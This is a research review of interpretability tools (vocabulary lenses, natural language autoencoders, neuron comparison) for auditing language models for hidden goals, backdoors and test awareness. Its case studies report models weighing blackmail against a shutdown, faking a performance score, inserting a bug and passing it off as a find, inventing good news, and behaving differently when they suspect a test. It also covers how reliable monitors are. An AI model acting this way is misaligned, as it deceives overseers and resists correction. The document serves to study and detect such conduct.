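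A vocabulary lens might struggle with these behaviours. It could show "regulation" both in a model that opposes AI regulation and in one that supports it. A secret loyalty might bring up a country's name, which would also appear in an innocent answer about that country. Deference might show up only as "yes" or "agree". These words are at best a reason to investigate further, and the auditor would need other evidence to learn the model's attitude.

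Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour itself. Stronger training against confessing made audits harder. Both organisms that Gurnee and colleagues studied had learned from synthetic documents, so the J-lens may have succeeded on models that were easier to audit. The best tools in AuditBench worked through prompts, so models trained on documents may be easier to audit because they reveal more in what they write, and not necessarily because the documents plant words in their activations.

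### Comparing neurons before and after training

Shone and Dunlap instead started from what training changed, comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They interpreted neurons using automatic descriptions, J-lens readings, and the passages that made them fire.

The audits covered three kinds of model organism. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when it sees a trigger. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output never mentions the trait. Subliminal learning is an especially useful test because the model cannot have learned a word for the trait from its repetition in the training text. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

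This method compares the audited model with the original to find a neuron that has changed, then uses the J-lens to help show what that neuron contributes. The lens therefore does not have to find the secret by itself. The auditor needs the original model, which the developer will have but an outside auditor may not.

Backdoors may be particularly hard to detect with methods that depend on words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put its own trigger into words even when other interpretability tools can detect it. An NLA or a vocabulary lens might then miss the trigger. Comparing neurons would not depend on the model having a word for it.

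Neurons can also detect harmful text without any labelled examples, and they generally did so better than searches for keywords or similar passages. Adding a neuron's vector to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, a process developers sometimes use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports the results for 23 public models that had supposedly unlearned material useful for cyberattacks. On a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, their accuracy had dropped towards chance. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the original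 model had answered correctly.

This check used only the models' output probabilities, but examining the neurons helped to explain the results. With the unlearning methods that scored best on the standard test, some neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity, adding noise that disrupted how the model computed the answer. With several other methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing.

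In the models that suppress the answer in their late layers, the middle layers still seem to compute it, so a vocabulary lens might find it there. In the models that add noise, the answer might never form during a multiple-choice question. A lens then wouldn't show it, even though the model still had the knowledge.

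## Readings from production models, and what an auditor may conclude

When a company trains a model for release, nobody knows beforehand what an audit should find. If a lens shows "fraud" while the model is running, the auditor has to judge whether the word reflects a plan to commit fraud, a concern about it, or something in the prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They picked these cases, so the readings show what the lens can turn up but not how often it does.

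### A blackmail test

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails the executive.

The words in the lens changed as the model read the emails, before it had written anything. The lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail" during the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" during the shutdown announcement. Just before the model's reply, the words included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

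Gurnee and colleagues take these words to mean that the model noticed the opportunity for blackmail, saw the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considered coercion. The last claim is the least certain, because any careful reader of those emails would think of blackmail, including one who would never do it, and the model did not attempt it in any of 180 ordinary runs.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a possible test. To check this, the researchers suppressed the J-lens directions for a set of words about tests and make-believe, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

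| | Ordinary runs | Test words suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The blackmail attempts are the more informative result, because suppressing these directions makes the model less likely to write such words almost by definition. The suspicion was apparently one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, since the altered model still declined to blackmail in 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds.

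The comparison would be stronger with a third set of runs in which the researchers suppressed the same number of unrelated directions. Without those runs, we can't rule out that some of the 13 attempts came from general damage to the model's judgement.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about what the test was measuring seem to explain part of this difference. So an auditor who sees "fictional" in the lens output has reason to distrust the test result, but may not know whether it is too favourable or too harsh.

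### Readings that nobody checked by intervention

A prompt injection is text planted in a document or web page to manipulate a model that reads it. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditing agent returned invented results, alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described research progress it had made up.

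Within the results the model invented, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud", "poison" and the Chinese character for "fake". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised a prompt injection and therefore left the results out. The evidence for recognition seems good, since the words are specific and the omitted results really were fake. Their explanation for the omission is a guess. Recognising an attack doesn't explain why the model invented good news instead of warning the user. One could test the explanation by suppressing "fake" and "injection" and checking whether the model then reported the omitted results.

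In another test, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and did so by editing the file that contained the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation" partway through a field name. The lens also showed "realistic" on minor words of the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, which fits a plan to make the numbers look plausible.

An auditor can find the edit in the transcript without a lens. The lens adds some evidence that the model registered what it was doing and had not just misunderstood the task. But the word "manipulation" is weak evidence by itself, because programmers also talk about data manipulation.

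When a word appears in a reading can matter more than which word it is. In a coding session, Opus 4.6 looked for a security bug, failed to find one, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. In the lens readings, "panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add". The model's text contained no word related to deception until later, so a monitor that watched the readings for "fake" could have raised an alarm slightly before one that read the text.

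Such a monitor would also raise false alarms. In another case, the lens showed "hiding" as Opus 4.6 called a tool. The model later corrected the tool's wrong result without telling the user, but the word appeared before the tool had returned that result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. In a separate experiment, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the model was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous", which described the user's situation.

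Changing one detail of the prompt is an easy way to find out what a word refers to. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the lens showed "safe" and "safely". In the score-editing case, an auditor could rerun the transcript with an instruction that permits the edit. If "manipulation" still appeared, it would probably refer to manipulating data. An auditor who can change activations could then suppress the word and look for a change in behaviour, as in the blackmail test.

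### Turning a suspicion into a score

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to measure suspicion of testing across many transcripts. At each position, they took the lens's log-probabilities for two words and subtracted the average for a set $C$ of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar":

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log q(\text{fictional}) + \log q(\text{simulation})\big] - \tfrac{1}{100}\sum_{w \in C}\log q(w)$$

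They averaged $s$ over the layers where the lens works well. Subtracting the control words keeps the score from rising just because the lens spreads its probability differently at some positions.

No true answers were available, so the lens score was compared with the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in sentences. An NLA-based system had examined about 94,000 positions at the start of Opus 4.6's turns and flagged 198 as showing a suspicion that the model did not express. The lens score separated those 198 positions from 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853.

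The agreement is good, but the scores would not make an efficient alarm. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the others. An auditor would have to check roughly 6,500 extra positions to find 99 flagged ones, though some of the 6,500 might be real cases that the NLA missed.

The score also only partly separated tests from real use. The highest-scoring tests, which included the blackmail scenario, were two or three units above ordinary traffic. Twelve of the 16 tests scored above Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and ten scored above its internal chat conversations.

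The choice of words could explain some of the overlap. "Fictional" also ranked high when someone asked Claude to play a character, with no sign that the model suspected a test. When Donnelly and colleagues used Anthropic's word list to predict when their model would mark a prompt as a test, the AUROC was 0.676 on real user conversations and 0.446 on the prompts they call Triggers. Gurnee and colleagues present their score as a proof of concept and suggest using more words and having a language model filter out irrelevant hits.

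### Suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unstated suspicion of being tested in Opus 4.6 on 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of capability. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activations. A grader model then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus thought it was in a test, and one description with such signs was enough to flag the transcript.

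The share of flagged transcripts exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never stated a suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the share was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was below 1% for real Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

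The 5% line is only a rough noise level. It comes from a test in which the method flagged two of 50 coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small error rates also add up, because the method flags a transcript if the grader flags any one of 50 descriptions. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. Results just above 5% therefore mean little, but 26% is hard to explain as noise.

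Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect it.

- They built a steering direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share was equal or lower on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

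Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with the J-lens, and its score moved in the same directions. The realistic prompts lowered the score on all eleven tests, and the drop was significant on eight. Because a lens and an NLA work so differently, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Neither check fully separates a belief about being tested from a representation of tests as a topic. Adding a direction derived from the idea of a test and then finding that idea in the readings is partly circular. And a realistic rewrite removes exam-like wording along with the grounds for suspicion. One description that counted as suspicion said the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model could recognise a familiar format without drawing any conclusion about its situation. (The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions that mentioned only a task's format.)

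The most surprising result came from the blackmail test, where the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did. The 50 random tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model said it suspected a test, but even tokens right next to that passage produced descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion. The NLA could therefore miss a suspicion that the model had written down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their percentages to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something.

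### Giving the lens to an automated auditor

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an AI investigator could use the J-lens. They gave it six Opus 4.6 transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had represented while producing the transcripts. The investigator could request readings at any token. A judge model gave the investigator's verdict on each claim a score out of ten, half for the right answer and half for the evidence. Other investigators did the same task with SAE features or NLA descriptions.

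The investigator did modestly better with the J-lens than with SAE features on four claims and worse on one. The J-lens roughly matched the NLA on four of the six transcripts, including a blackmail scenario and a planned rhyme, and did much worse on the other two.

| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| An even number in reply to a request for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| A reply in Russian to an English message | 6.0 | 9.9 |

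In the number transcript, the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. One claim was that the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator called the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. That was fair, because the presence of "reward" in the list does not show which answer the model expects would be rewarded.

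An NLA's description can include that relation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether it affected the model's behaviour. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, so that it described even numbers as penalised. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model gave odd numbers more often, and this change had a larger effect than a random one. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

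In the Russian transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions of positions before the word "vodka" mentioned a Russian speaker. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions, so the investigator concluded that the model had not yet represented the user as Russian.

There is independent evidence that the NLA was right. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The lens therefore seems to have missed something real, at least at the one layer that the investigator could read. (Its instructions advised it to trust ideas that recurred across layers, which it had no way to check.)

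The comparison favours the NLA, because the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study. Every investigator also had the claims in advance, and checking a claim is easier than thinking of it, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the lens would lead an auditor to an unexpected problem.

### How much an empty reading is worth

The Russian transcript shows how an auditor can go wrong by treating an empty reading as proof of absence. To turn the lens's error rates into a level of suspicion, let $p$ be the probability, before looking, that the model holds the concept. Let $c$ be the lens's catch rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Then

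$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{lens shows nothing}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is considering how to mislead a user, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. These numbers and the catch rates below are invented.

| Catch rate | Suspicion before | After an empty reading | After a positive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
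| 25% | 20% | 16% | 56% |

If the catch rate is 80%, an empty reading might justify moving on to another transcript, but at 25% the auditor learns very little from it. A positive reading is useful at either rate, but it needs a second check because even at 80% there is a one in five chance that the alarm is false.

Reading more positions may not help. If ten empty readings were independent, each with a 25% chance of catching the concept, they would lower the suspicion from 20% to about 2%. But if the lens misses the concept because its vocabulary has no word for it, all ten readings will miss it, and the suspicion should stay near 16%, where the first empty reading left it.

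Several kinds of content probably have low catch rates.

- A well-practised behaviour may not use word directions at all, as with Claude's line breaks.
- A concept may have no one-token name. "Prompt injection" came through as two separate words that a reader had to put together. For longer concepts, even the best phrase-based lens in Gong and colleagues' tests listed only about half.
- The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. "User", "deceive" and "model" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user or that it thinks the user is deceiving it.
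- In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise.

An auditor can roughly estimate how often a lens would catch a hidden concept by testing the lens on similar ones, but these tests won't help with a behaviour so thoroughly learned that the model no longer represents it in words.

Because of practised behaviour and missing words, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. They recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for closer review.

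### Which tool for which job

A vocabulary lens is most useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. For example, it showed "panic" at the comma without anyone having to suspect panic first. It also takes little enough compute to run over many transcripts. Some readings make no sense, though, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often.

Once the auditor has a specific suspicion, a supervised probe is usually a better choice. It can check all traffic for one property with even less compute than a lens, and the auditor can measure its error rates on labelled examples. Simple methods can also work well for changing a known property. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where adding a direction to the activations was more effective than more complex methods. But Donnelly and colleagues' results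 show that a direction that changes behaviour may be useless for detecting it, so an auditor should test each use separately.

SAE features and written descriptions can express things that single words leave out. In one Opus 4.6 transcript, a calculator tool that researchers had rigged returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the influence of SAE features on the reply. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the question, had more influence on it than one for numbers ending in 92, which confirmed the hypothesis from the NLA. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the misreported number, so the researchers read them as the model noticing the discrepancy and not as a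 plan to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, because of the computation required. An auditor could use a lens to choose which positions to examine and an NLA to describe them, but would then miss whatever the lens missed. Having the descriptions is also far from enough to guarantee success. In the audit of the reward-bias model, Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

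Asking direct questions about an activation seems less reliable so far. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer such questions. In Donnelly and colleagues' test on real user conversations, an oracle scored an AUROC of 0.562, while the best J-lens readout scored 0.821. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could change their own oracles' scores by ten points. They also point out that an oracle can guess from the question. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it can answer plausibly without reading much from the activation.

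Auditors may soon need these tools more, because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on methods for translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
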